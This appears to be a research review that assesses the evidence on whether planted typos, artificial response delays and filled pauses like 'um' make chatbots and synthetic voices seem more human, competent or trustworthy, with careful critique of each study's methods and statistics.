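Seeming human is only one possible benefit of a mistake. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that a blunder can also make someone more likeable, which they call the pratfall effect. Elliot Aronson and colleagues (1966) had students listen to a recording of a man trying out for a quiz team. Students who heard him answer nearly every question correctly liked him more if he then spilled coffee on himself, but the same accident made a mediocre contestant less likeable.

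Something similar can happen with robots. Nicole Mirnig and colleagues (2017) had people interact with a humanoid robot that either made mistakes or performed flawlessly. People liked the faulty robot better but did not rate it as significantly more human-like. Bührke and colleagues cited this result as a reason to expect that typos would help Laura, and found the opposite. Users see a robot's mistake as it happens, just as the students heard the coffee spill, while a misspelled prompt in a booking form looks like an error that someone made earlier and failed to catch.

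The pratfall effect also suggests that a mistake is safest after an agent has shown that it is competent. Angela and Laura both misspelled their opening greeting, before they had shown any competence. Bluvstein and colleagues nevertheless found that corrected typos made agents seem warmer but no less competent, perhaps because everyone makes typos.

The results for helpfulness are mixed. A corrected typo raised the agent's expected helpfulness from 4.02 to 5.12 in Study 1C and from 4.10 to 4.59 in Study 3. In Study 1A, the live interview, the difference between 4.70 and 4.91 was not statistically significant. Bluvstein and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Angela asked questions and offered no solutions. They also report an indirect effect of typos on helpfulness, even in Study 1A, because people who thought Angela more human also thought it more helpful. But participants gave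 both ratings one after the other, so someone who simply enjoyed the chat could have rated Angela higher on both.

In the two studies with a clear gain, the agent had only said hello when participants predicted how helpful it would be. In Study 3, the typo raised expected helpfulness by about half a point, but participants expected a declared chatbot to be almost a full point less helpful than an agent whose identity was unclear (3.61 compared with 4.54). A planted typo would therefore not make up for the loss a company takes by disclosing its chatbot.

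In studies that measured trust, mistakes have usually reduced it. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts* tested short passages containing misspellings that also occur on real health websites, such as "pisitive" and "esstimate". Each additional misspelling reduced trustworthiness by a similar amount. These were finished texts rather than chats, so readers could not see the writer correct a mistake. Bührke and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people also trusted a chatbot less when it made typing errors. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, an experiment with robots that don't look human, found that people trusted incorrect behaviour least, so the likeability of a faulty robot is poor evidence that mistakes build trust.

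*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how perceived humanness and trust can diverge. Across more than 2,000 interactions, people who found the language model warm were more likely to see it as human-like and to trust it. Those who found it competent were also more likely to trust it, but no more likely to see it as human-like. These are correlations, and the study did not examine typos. If the pattern holds for typos, a corrected one that makes the chatbot seem warmer but no less competent could raise both perceived humanness and trust, while a string of uncorrected ones could lower trust without making the chatbot seem less human.

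Bluvstein and colleagues came closest to measuring reliance in Study 1C, where participants were more willing to consider a recommendation from the agent with the corrected typo. This was a stated intention about an imaginary phone problem, so it doesn't show what people would actually do. None of these typo experiments had a chatbot give a wrong answer and recorded whether people followed it, so they provide no evidence on whether a typo makes people more or less likely to accept bad advice.

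### Do typos still suggest a human in 2026?

Bluvstein and colleagues used simple scripted chatbots. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have got used to language models that almost never misspell a word, which could make a typo stronger evidence that the writer is human. But typos could also be weaker evidence now, because anyone can tell a language model to misspell.

Recent experiments with language models don't isolate the effect of typos. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) varied whether the models' prompts asked for errors in spelling, grammar and capitalisation. The most successful prompt told the model that its spelling "isn't great", but the prompts also differed in personality and in whether they told the model that it was human. Zhou and Hu's pilot was too small to show whether typos have an effect.

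The later three-party test suggests that a model doesn't need misspellings to seem human. The first version of that study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), printed the persona prompt in full. The prompt told the model never to end a sentence with a full stop, never to use an apostrophe for missing letters, and to keep most replies under five words. It did not ask for misspelled words, yet judges usually picked GPT-4.5 with this prompt over the real person as the human. Writing "dont" is a small deliberate error, but it looks like a habit of casual texting, and nobody would send a second message to correct it.

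*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) offers a rare count of how often people and models misspell words. Seventeen people and several AI agents held three-minute group chats in rooms of four, then tried to identify the humans. The people made about twice as many spelling errors as the AI agents. Of the four models, Qwen2.5-14B misspelled most, at close to the human rate, and people were least accurate at identifying it (64%), while gpt-oss-20b misspelled least and was the easiest to identify (74%). This pattern could easily be a coincidence with only four models and 17 people, and the models also differed in how much they wrote. All four were small even for the time, and a stronger model could follow an instruction to misspell at any rate its designer wanted.

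A two-to-one difference in misspelling rates is fairly weak evidence of who wrote a message. If a message is equally likely to come from a human or a machine, and human messages are twice as likely to contain a misspelling, seeing one raises the chance that a human wrote it from 50% to 67%. But the AI agents in these chats each sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person did. In a room with equal numbers of both, a misspelled message would therefore come from a human only 36% of the time. As machines produce a larger share of the messages, a misspelled message becomes less likely to be from a human, even if machines continue to spell better than people.

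Outside the laboratory, the reputation of typos has changed. Nicole Ellison, a professor at the University of Michigan, found in past research that people saw typos as a bad sign. In online dating, for instance, typos suggested that the writer was uneducated or didn't care. Hindi (2026), in *Does a typo prove you're human?*, quotes Ellison's view that a typo may now signal that "you actually do care", because you wrote the message yourself. Vermes, in *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They're Not AI*, reports a similar argument by Michael Waters in The Atlantic that many of us will spend time on a long email if we sense that a person wrote it line by line.

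Some people change their own writing to seem human. Peter Sleiman, the creative director of a video agency, told Veltman (2025) of NPR that he sometimes makes little typos on purpose. To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn’t Use AI* describes a copywriter in Brooklyn who adds exclamation points and phrases like "hey yo, for real." *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) reports that by October 2026, software that claims to detect AI text was also pushing writers to change their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation.

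These stories describe writers' fears, which may not match what readers conclude. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants read pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI system. They found the AI text easier to read about 70% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. At least some readers therefore took polish as a sign of a human author, though the tendency was weaker among those who received feedback on their answers.

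People who use AI to write can add typos as easily as people who don't. A browser extension called Sinceerly does this for them, roughening AI-written emails so that they seem human. According to ISPR's *Sinceerly uses AI to make your AI-generated emails seem more human* (2026), its creator, Horwitz, calls it "the anti-Grammarly" and started it as a joke, though it charges $4.99 after a few free uses. Andy O'Bryan, who co-founded an online group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, told To Vima that he now comes across otherwise perfect paragraphs with one mistake standing out "like a sore thumb", and that his reaction was "try harder". He might react the same way today to Angela's two typos in an otherwise flawless interview.

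## Do slower replies make people trust a chatbot more?

A planted delay is harder to detect than a planted typo because it looks just like a real one. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) used planted delays to test the effect of waiting on its own. In the study, 240 Americans who regularly used AI assistants used a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software requested each reply immediately, held it back until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, and then displayed it at the same speed for everyone. Each participant had the same delay for all three of their tasks, which involved either creating things, such as a slogan, or working on advice, such as a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. During the wait, participants saw a pulsing cursor with no label such as "thinking".

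Participants rated the replies once, after the last task, on a scale from 1 to 7. The same model seemed more thoughtful when it was slower, but waiting 20 seconds instead of 9 added almost nothing. Average thoughtfulness was 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. Average usefulness was 6.19 at 2 seconds and 6.44 at 9. The difference in usefulness between 2 and 20 seconds was not statistically significant, although the abstract suggests that replies seemed more useful at 20.

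Delay did not significantly change trust. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant" ranged from 5.80 to 6.19 across the groups. Delay also made no significant difference to how clear or relevant the replies seemed, or to how well the assistant seemed to understand the task. Trust scores this high leave limited room for improvement, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, although thoughtfulness scores were about as high and did rise.

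Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. If delay had no effect and the ratings were independent, at least one of the seven would show a result as strong as the one for usefulness about 18% of the time. A result as strong as the one for thoughtfulness would appear only about 5% of the time, so the evidence for that effect is stronger.

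Delay didn't measurably change what people did, either. They sent about as many prompts and copied the model's text about as often whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. Copying is a crude measure of reliance, and the researchers planted no errors in the replies, so the experiment can't show whether a delay would make people more likely to follow a wrong answer.

Only 140 of the 240 participants said afterwards that they had noticed a delay. The share was 27% among those who waited 2 seconds, 66% among those who waited 9 and 82% among those who waited 20. When the researchers asked these 140 people how the delay had affected them, about 45% described little or no effect. About 31% (43 people, or 18% of all participants) took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. The question listed thoughtfulness and trustworthiness among the qualities a delay might affect, which could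 have suggested the idea to some of them. Another 14% of the 140 suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits.

In the experiment, a slower model seemed more thoughtful to participants, but they did not think it understood the task better or trust its information more. This finding supports a narrower claim than the one Felicia Tan made to Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that designers who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

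### New and experienced users

Designers were delaying chatbots' replies long before GPT-4o, usually to make conversations feel natural. Lufthansa slowed its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it answered unnaturally fast. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) found that delays, which varied from message to message, made a chatbot seem more human, increased social presence and left users more satisfied with the conversation.

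Gnewuch and colleagues build their explanation on Clifford Nass's finding that people apply social rules to computers. A person needs time to read, think and type, so a chatbot that replies after a brief delay fits what users know from chatting with people. They also recognised that a delay could reduce satisfaction where people expect a fast answer.

Kim, Shams and Kim (2025) point out in *From Seconds to Sentiments* that earlier findings also conflicted. In 1999, Youngme Moon found that information was more persuasive after a delay of 5 to 10 seconds than after one of up to 1 second or 13 to 18 seconds. But in 2007, Thomas Holtgraves and colleagues found that a chatbot seemed more conscientious and extroverted when it answered in 1 second than in 10.

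The researchers who ran the 2018 experiment later found a possible reason for the disagreement in a laboratory experiment published in 2022. In it, 202 people recruited from a European university asked what they knew was a chatbot to help them find a better mobile phone plan. It replied either almost instantly, in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, or after an average of 2.3 seconds. About half the participants had never used a chatbot before.

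The delay increased social presence by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale among these novices, but reduced it by 0.51 points among people who had used chatbots. An experiment that ignored experience could easily have found no overall effect, because the two effects would nearly have cancelled out.

The groups differed mainly in how they reacted to the instant chatbot. Experienced users gave it a social presence score 1.13 points higher than novices did, but the two groups gave the delayed chatbot similar scores. Novices seem to have found instant replies strange, while experienced users were used to them. Participants who gave higher social presence scores were also more willing to use the chatbot again, particularly if they were novices. The experiment did not measure trust. The researchers couldn't assign experience at random, so people who had used chatbots may have differed from novices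 in other ways, such as their interest in technology.

Almost all university students in 2026 have probably used a chatbot. If the 2022 pattern still held, a short delay would now reduce social presence for most users. But the experienced users of 2022 had mostly used chatbots with stored answers, which can reply at once. People used to language models may react differently.

### Explaining the wait

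In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) measured trust directly and tested whether an explanation would change the effect of a delay. They ran their main experiment in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release, and analysed ratings from 194 people. Each participant watched a video of someone asking a chatbot about astronomy. The replies arrived either after about 0.3 seconds or after a delay that depended on their length and complexity, such as 3.9 seconds for a reply of four sentences.

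Some participants also saw an explanation before each reply. Those using the instant chatbot read that it was searching its knowledge base for the best match, while those using the delayed chatbot read that it was using the question as a prompt for its latest AI model. Both explanations were false, since both chatbots showed prepared answers.

| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
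|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 5.58 | 5.91 |
| With explanation | 6.04 | 5.81 |

Overall, the delay did not significantly affect trust. Without explanations, people trusted the delayed chatbot slightly more, and Zhang and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = .044). That figure appears to come from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about .09, above the conventional threshold of .05. Explanations raised trust in the instant chatbot by 0.46 points but had no significant effect on trust in the delayed one.

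The researchers suggest that people had come to expect a delay from chatbots like ChatGPT, so only an instant reply needed explaining. This is plausible, but they did not ask participants what they had expected. The explanations also named different sources, and an answer from a "knowledge base" may sound more reliable than one from an AI model. Showing both explanations at both speeds would have separated these possibilities.

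A typing indicator is a simpler way to explain a wait. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, 214 university students watched a video of a customer booking a hotel room through a chatbot. The chatbot replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds, with or without moving dots during the wait.

Without the dots, average satisfaction was 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies, 5.62 for a 5-second delay and 4.40 for a 20-second delay. Adding the dots to the 20-second delay raised satisfaction to 5.45, which reversed most of the drop but was still below the score for instant replies. The dots made no significant difference at the shorter delays.

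Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to social presence, because students who felt more human contact were also more satisfied. But the moving dots also show that the software is still working, whereas 20 seconds with nothing on screen can look like a crash. A spinning wheel would show the same thing without suggesting that someone is typing. The experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show whether that suggestion matters. It also measured satisfaction rather than trust.

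The long delay did much more harm here than in Tan and colleagues' experiment, where participants also saw no typing indicator, only a pulsing cursor. The task may be one reason, since a 20-second wait is easier to accept before a paragraph of new writing than before a routine question about a hotel booking. The students were also watching someone else's conversation, which took about three minutes with the long delay and less than one without it.

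The effect of a delay may also depend on what the chatbot writes. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues showed 164 people a chatbot handling a complaint about unexpected hotel charges. When it replied without sympathy, a long delay reduced willingness to use such a chatbot from 4.43 to 3.25. When it expressed sympathy, a moderate delay increased willingness to use it. Instant sympathy may seem automatic, but this result could also reflect what people expect when they complain.

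### Younger and older adults

Age could affect how people react to waiting. In *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, Wang and Lo (2025) had 160 people in Taiwan chat with companion chatbots for five days. The chatbots used a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They replied either almost immediately or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds.

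Among people aged 18 to 23, average satisfaction was 4.11 out of 7 with fast replies and 3.29 with delayed ones. Among people aged 56 to 81, it was 3.89 with fast replies and 4.20 with delayed ones. The age groups' reactions differed by a statistically significant amount, and Wang and Lo conclude that older adults prefer delayed responses.

Their results don't establish such a preference. They did not test the older group's 0.31-point increase separately, and ratings varied enough between individuals that chance could easily produce a difference that size. Older adults were also no more willing to use the delayed chatbot in future, scoring it 4.64 compared with 4.73 for the fast one. Long delays clearly put off the younger participants, but the older ones may simply not have minded them.

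The results also may not apply to an assistant that replies as one character, because every message received replies from four characters, including one designed to be negative. Wang and Lo asked about social presence, satisfaction and intention to use the chatbots, but not about trust.

### Effort as a sign of quality

Besides social presence, another possible explanation for Tan and colleagues' result is the effort heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people treat effort as evidence of quality. A slower reply may seem more thoughtful without seeming to come from a person. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, describe an experiment by Justin Kruger and colleagues in which people judged two paintings by the same artist and rated a painting more highly when they believed it had taken 18 hours rather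 than 4.

In 2011, Ryan Buell and Michael Norton simulated websites for services such as flight search. Some sites made people wait but showed the work they were doing, for example by naming each airline as they searched it. People sometimes preferred these slower sites to ones that returned identical results instantly. Buell and Norton called this the "labor illusion" and argued that people who saw the work felt the service had made an effort for them, and valued it more in return.

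The important factor was visible work, not waiting alone. Tan and colleagues' participants saw only a pulsing cursor, so those who inferred deliberation had to imagine the work. The effect was correspondingly modest, although the two sets of experiments differ too much to compare directly.

Slow responses can also make people trust a machine less. In seven experiments with 1,928 participants in total, Efendić and colleagues examined how people judge fast and slow predictions. In one experiment, 486 people imagined working as sales officers who received forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. The researchers described each forecast as fast or slow, with phrases such as "straight away" and "after a long pause".

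| Average perceived accuracy, from 1 to 7 | Fast forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Taking longer raised the colleague's perceived accuracy by 1.51 points and lowered the algorithm's by 0.22. The algorithm's drop was small but statistically significant, and the effect was in the same direction in most of the other experiments.

Participants believed that a slow forecast had taken more effort, whether it came from a colleague or an algorithm. About 81% considered sales forecasting difficult for a human, while 79% considered it easy for an algorithm. Extra effort made the colleague seem more accurate because the task seemed to need it, but the algorithm's perceived effort was unrelated to its perceived accuracy. Perceived effort therefore doesn't explain why people trusted the slow algorithm less. Efendić and colleagues suggest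 that people may assume a slow algorithm is buggy.

In two smaller experiments, the researchers varied the difficulty directly by telling participants that a forecast rested on either plenty of information or very little. People generally judged slow forecasts more accurate than fast ones when the task was difficult. But in both experiments, slowness still helped the human colleague more than the algorithm.

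The bias also affected choices that involved money. Efendić and colleagues showed 200 people an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, with a response time beside each one. The fast predictions had supposedly taken about 1 to 3 seconds and the slow ones about 11 to 13. Participants chose three predictions and earned five pence for each correct one. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, although the researchers had assigned the times at random.

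This measure is closer to reliance than a trust rating is, because people acted on the predictions they chose. But it doesn't measure overreliance, because the researchers did not test whether a fast response made people more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

People may judge a slow algorithm more harshly as they keep using it. In another football experiment, each participant saw either 12 fast predictions or 12 slow ones. The slow algorithm's perceived quality was 0.44 points lower than the fast one's on the first match and 0.78 points lower by the last. An added delay that seems harmless in a short test could therefore do more harm in a product people use every day.

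The type of task could explain why these findings differ from those of Tan and colleagues. People think of forecasting as calculation, which a computer should do quickly, while writing and advice seem to benefit from thought. But the methods also differed, since Efendić and colleagues described the delays in words or numbers, whereas Tan and colleagues made people wait. Most of the forecasting experiments also showed each participant both fast and slow responses, which makes speed more noticeable.

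Both sets of findings also fit expectancy violations theory, which began with research on behaviour such as standing too close to someone. According to the theory, unexpected behaviour attracts attention and makes people look for a reason, and they then judge the behaviour favourably or unfavourably. Seitz and Bekmeier-Feuerhahn (2023) used this reasoning in *'Please, Just Make Service Faster'* to predict that human-like delays would make customers less willing to use a service chatbot, because they expect self-service to be fast.

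The theory can explain why novices dislike instant replies, why experienced users dislike delays, and why forecasters distrust a slow algorithm. This flexibility is also a weakness, because unless researchers measure expectations beforehand, they can find a violated expectation to explain almost any result. The 2022 experiment inferred people's expectations from whether they had used a chatbot. Efendić and colleagues came closer to measuring expectations by asking how difficult the task was for an algorithm, but they did not ask how long the algorithm should take.

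### Do people now expect AI to pause?

Much of this evidence comes from before people commonly used language models. Buell and Norton studied websites, Efendić and colleagues studied forecasting algorithms, and the 2022 experiment on prior experience used a chatbot with prepared dialogues. Some newer experiments did not involve live language models either, as Zhang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues showed videos of scripted conversations. Participants in the studies by Wang and Lo and by Tan and colleagues did talk to language models, but the models used, GPT-3 and GPT-4o, did not spend extra time reasoning before they answered.

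Many current models work through intermediate steps before answering, and companies often let users choose between a faster mode and a slower one that reasons for longer. With these models, a longer wait often means the system has done more computing, which can make the answer better. People who have learned this might read a pause as a sign of care, and would then be more easily impressed by a delay added for effect.

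Tan and colleagues chose 20 seconds as a realistic response time for a reasoning model. Their participants did not find replies more thoughtful after 20 seconds than after 9, which is evidence that they had not learned to associate longer waits with better reasoning. The evidence is weak because participants used an ordinary chat window without the "thinking" labels that often accompany a reasoning model's pause. The researchers left these labels out to isolate the effect of time.

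Tan and colleagues suggest that, as models become faster, people may come to expect quick replies and stop seeing them as shallow, while remaining sensitive to delays longer than they are used to. They present this as a possibility for future research and did not measure how long participants expected to wait.

Labels might change the result in either direction. Buell and Norton's work suggests that visible reasoning would make a wait seem more worthwhile, but Zhang and colleagues found that explaining a delay did not increase trust. GPT-6 can also start answering in ChatGPT while it is still thinking, so the wait before the first word no longer shows how long the model worked on the whole answer.

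## What do people infer when a machine says "um"?

People often fill pauses in conversation with "um" or "uh", and listeners use those sounds to judge what the speaker is doing and how much the speaker knows. Most of the evidence comes from people talking to other people. The few experiments with synthetic voices have produced conflicting results on whether "um" makes a speaker seem less competent, and most did not measure trust.

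### What "um" does between people

*Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) argues that "uh" and "um" are English words with slightly different meanings. Speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" a longer one. Listeners infer anything further from the context, such as that the speaker has forgotten a name. The same sound can have opposite effects. A speaker who says "uh" in the middle of a thought usually wants to keep talking, but in one recorded interview an applicant said "now I have to see the uh" and the interviewer finished the sentence for her.

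Clark and Fox Tree's main evidence is a collection of 50 face-to-face conversations among British adults, mostly academics, recorded between 1961 and 1976. Most of the speakers did not know they were being recorded, and Clark and Fox Tree left out those who did. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time. Pauses after "um" were almost three times as long on average as pauses after "uh".

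The idea came from an experiment that Smith and Clark published in 1993. They asked 25 students 40 general knowledge questions each, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. Students took 2.23 seconds on average when they answered without a filler, 2.65 seconds when they said "uh" first, and 8.83 seconds when they said "um". Before they had found an answer, the students seemed to sense how long the search would take.

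In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) tested whether listeners notice any of this. They repeated the question-and-answer experiment, then played the recorded replies to other people, who judged how well each speaker seemed to know the answer. A long pause before an answer lowered the rating, but a long pause before a reply such as "I don't know" raised it, presumably because hesitating before giving up suggests that the speaker had something to search for.

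Brennan and Williams then edited the recordings to control the pauses. Listeners rated answers lower after a filled pause than after a silent one, and non-answers again showed the reverse effect. The results for "um" and "uh" did not differ in a way that supported separate meanings, so listeners apparently did not use the distinction that Clark and Fox Tree later drew between the two.

Fillers also affect how confident a speaker seems in longer speech. *The importance of fillers for text representations of speech transcripts* (2020) reports that keeping the fillers in transcripts of monologues helped software predict how confident listeners found the speaker.

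### Signal or symptom?

Fillers might be a side effect of a speaker's difficulty that listeners have learned to interpret, just as a cough can reveal a cold without being a message about it. In 2005, Daniel O'Connell and Sabine Kowal measured the pauses in six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. They found that no silence followed most of her uses of "um" and "uh", and argued that fillers are not signals of delay.

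The linguist Mark Liberman (2014), in *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*, checked the dispute against Switchboard, the telephone conversations that Hassan and colleagues later used. Among about 90,000 fillers, silence followed "um" 74% of the time and "uh" 49% of the time, much as Clark and Fox Tree would expect. But the silences were about equally long after either sound.

Clark and Fox Tree (2014), in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, reply that a filler is part of the delay, so a speaker can delay without falling silent, and that "um" takes longer to say than "uh". They also object that Liberman did not separate pauses between clauses from pauses within them. A second of silence is disruptive in the middle of a clause but unremarkable before a new one. In their own data, speakers were five times as likely to mark the longest silences with a filler within a clause as between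 clauses.

It remains unclear whether speakers use fillers to inform listeners. In 2012 Ian Finlayson and Martin Corley found that people were no more disfluent in dialogue than in monologue, which is some evidence against the idea that fillers are messages to a listener. But Walker, Risko and Kingstone found in *Social Influences on the, um, Use of, uh, Fillers* that people answering factual questions used more fillers with a human than with a computer, and more when an experimenter was merely present. They may have done so because an audience made them nervous, rather than to signal to it.

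Clark and Fox Tree's best argument is that English speakers who hesitate after "the" often say "thee-yuh" instead of "thuh, uh". To pronounce "the" that way, they must already have planned the "uh". This is good evidence that speakers anticipate their fillers, though they could do so without intending the fillers to communicate anything.

A filler is useful evidence that a speaker is having difficulty whether the speaker chose it or couldn't help it, so the dispute matters less to listeners than it might seem. A synthetic "um" is linked to difficulty only if a designer makes it so, but listeners may still hear it as a sign of difficulty.

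### A synthetic lecturer who hesitates

In *Pardon my disfluency*, Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely (2023) tested this reaction with a synthetic voice trained on a podcast about computer hardware. Twenty listeners each heard 14 clips of 30 to 40 seconds, which were either science lectures or instructions for outdoor skills such as building a shelter. The disfluent versions repeated four or eight words, with or without "um" between the repetitions, as in "measure the um the echoes".

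Adding "um" made the speaker seem less confident. It also lowered perceived task-related competence, which the researchers measured by asking how much listeners would rely on the speaker to teach them something new. It had no significant effect on general competence or friendliness. The researchers had expected disfluent speech to sound friendlier, a benefit designers often hope for.

The kind of repetition mattered as well as the number. People often repeat "the" or "a" at the start of a long phrase, but repeat words such as "in" or "by" much less often. When each clip had eight repetitions, the voice that repeated words like "in" and "by" seemed less confident and less competent. So a system that hesitates in unnatural places might make a worse impression than one that hesitates just as often but in more natural places.

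The results for sincerity are hard to use because they are reported inconsistently. Kirkland and colleagues report that a version with eight repetitions sounded more sincere than the version with four, but conclude in their discussion that more repetitions made the speaker seem less sincere.

The experiment also never tested an "um" in otherwise fluent speech, because every "um" came between repeated words. The researchers made the clips with fillers using a separate, more hesitant voice setting, so those clips may also have differed in rhythm or tone. The question about relying on the speaker measured only a stated preference, since participants didn't have to learn anything from the voice or decide whether to believe it.

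In a second experiment, Kirkland and colleagues gave listeners another reason for the disfluency. Thirty-two people heard lecture clips without "um", and for half of them the voice apologised for being anxious.

| Average general competence, from 1 to 7 | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent speech | 5.69 | 5.13 |
| Four repetitions | 4.69 | 5.19 |
| Eight repetitions, more usual words | 4.13 | 4.63 |
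| Eight repetitions, less usual words | 3.38 | 4.81 |

The least natural repetitions reduced perceived competence by more than two points without the apology, but with it, none of the differences in general competence were statistically significant. Listeners seem to have attributed the synthetic voice's repetitions to nervousness rather than ignorance. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 16 people, and the experiment does not show whether an apology would also excuse an "um".

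People also judge human speakers less favorably when they hesitate. *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Can Avcı and colleagues in which people watched videos of speakers giving directions. In the first, 42 people watched spontaneous speech. In the second, 43 people watched an actress say the same kinds of sentences fluently or with scripted stumbles. Both groups thought the disfluent speakers were less knowledgeable, and the speakers' hand gestures made no significant difference.

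This suggests that confident body language would not cancel the effect of "um" in an animated agent. Laura Pfeifer and Timothy Bickmore instead tried to match the body language to the hesitation. They first studied pairs of people talking and found that speakers often looked away while saying a filler, especially at the start of a turn. They then built an agent that did the same, described in *Should Agents Speak Like, um, Humans?* (2009). In a preliminary experiment, people had mixed attitudes towards the agent's use of fillers, even with realistically timed eye movements.

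### A picture game with the opposite result

*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) studied people in Ireland playing a game with a speech agent. They took turns naming a picture on a grid for the other to find. The agent's lines were recordings of a synthetic Irish voice. For 26 participants the agent began its descriptions with "uh" or "um", and for 30 it spoke fluently.

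Participants rated competence and dependability on one combined scale before and after the game. Ratings fell significantly for the fluent agent but barely changed for the disfluent one. Jacka and colleagues conclude that people perceived the disfluent agent as more competent.

That conclusion needs some care, because participants gave their first ratings before hearing the agent, so those ratings could only reflect their expectations. The fluent agent fell short of those expectations and the hesitant one met them, so "um" seems to have kept ratings from falling without raising them above what people had expected.

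The pictures may help explain why this result differs from Kirkland and colleagues'. Naming a drawing of a hammer takes no expertise, so an "um" gives little reason to doubt that the speaker knows the subject. The "um" also signals that a word is coming, which could help someone about to search a grid of 25 squares. Jacka and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The agent's fillers made no significant difference to how human it seemed. This is surprising if fillers are meant to imitate people, although a study with 56 people could easily miss a modest effect.

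Jacka and colleagues also tested whether people spoke differently to a hesitant agent. Sometimes the grid contained a large and a small version of the same object, with the large one visible only to the participant. If the object was a ring, for example, the agent could see only one, so calling it "the small ring" didn't help the agent identify it. The researchers expected people to take more account of what the agent could see when it was hesitant. If anything, people took less account of it, but the estimates were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

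Dependability is close to trust, but the scale combined it with competence, so the result does not show how much of the effect concerned each. The game also gave participants no feedback on their choices and no reason to question the agent's descriptions, so it shows little about whether they would have believed the agent on something important.

### Sounding human

Most of the evidence that hesitation makes a synthetic voice sound more human comes from people who listened to recordings. In Hassan and colleagues' study, for instance, listeners found conversations with added disfluencies slightly more spontaneous.

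Mokhtari, Hatano and colleagues (2026), in *Which One Sounds More Human-like?*, made a cleaner comparison by synthesising the same Japanese sentences with and without disfluencies. They trained the voice on the everyday conversations of a woman who speaks the Kinki dialect of the Osaka and Kyoto area. They inserted five features by hand: fillers, stretched sounds within words, an abrupt rise in pitch at the end of a phrase, an abrupt rise and fall in the same position, and phrases ending in a form of "to be" with a short particle. Significantly more respondents chose the disfluent speech as more human-like.

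Some of these features would not count as hesitation in English, so the result is as much about conversational style as about "um". Answers also varied with where in Japan respondents had grown up, particularly for certain clips. People may judge a synthetic voice partly by whether it hesitates like the speakers they know. Designers also cannot carry "um" from one language to another, since Japanese speakers say "eto" or "ano" instead. Respondents judged which voice sounded more human, so their answers do not show whether they would have trusted it more.

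Fillers can also mislead people about whether a speaker is human. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote openings for scam phone calls that included "um", "uh", short pauses and repetitions. They recorded the same scripts with two synthetic voices and two American men. Twenty-two people then heard all 16 clips and judged whether each speaker was human.

Listeners correctly identified clips as human or AI only 37.5% of the time, when guessing would have produced about 50%. A majority judged six of the eight synthetic clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be AI. Listeners often cited pauses, fillers, rhythm and emotion as reasons for their judgements. But the researchers had put the same fillers in both sets of clips, so hearing an "um" could not help listeners tell them apart.

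The human speakers read their hesitations from a script, which may have made them sound artificial. With only two voices of each kind, one stilted reader or one unusually good synthetic voice could also have greatly affected the score. Bhatti and colleagues did not measure whether people would trust the callers or do what they asked.

### When an "um" helps and when it costs

Together, these experiments suggest that hesitation makes a voice sound more natural but its speaker less sure. However, the listeners who found disfluent speech more spontaneous or human did not rate competence, and those who found a hesitant lecturer less competent did not rate humanness. Jacka and colleagues measured both. Their hesitant agent seemed no more human than the fluent one, and its competence ratings held up better.

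The task probably affects which result a study finds, because it changes how listeners interpret the hesitation. In a lecture, "um" suggests that the speaker doesn't know the material well. In casual conversation or a picture game, it may suggest only that the speaker is choosing a word. The apology for anxiety worked similarly, by giving listeners a harmless cause. If this explanation is right, an assistant that says "um" before giving the boiling point of water should lose more credibility than one that says it before suggesting a birthday present.

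Brennan and Williams found that hesitating makes speakers seem less knowledgeable if they then give an answer, but more knowledgeable if they don't. An assistant that says "um, I don't know" might therefore seem to know more than one that says "I don't know" at once, regardless of what either system has stored. This prediction is based on recordings of people and may not hold for machines.

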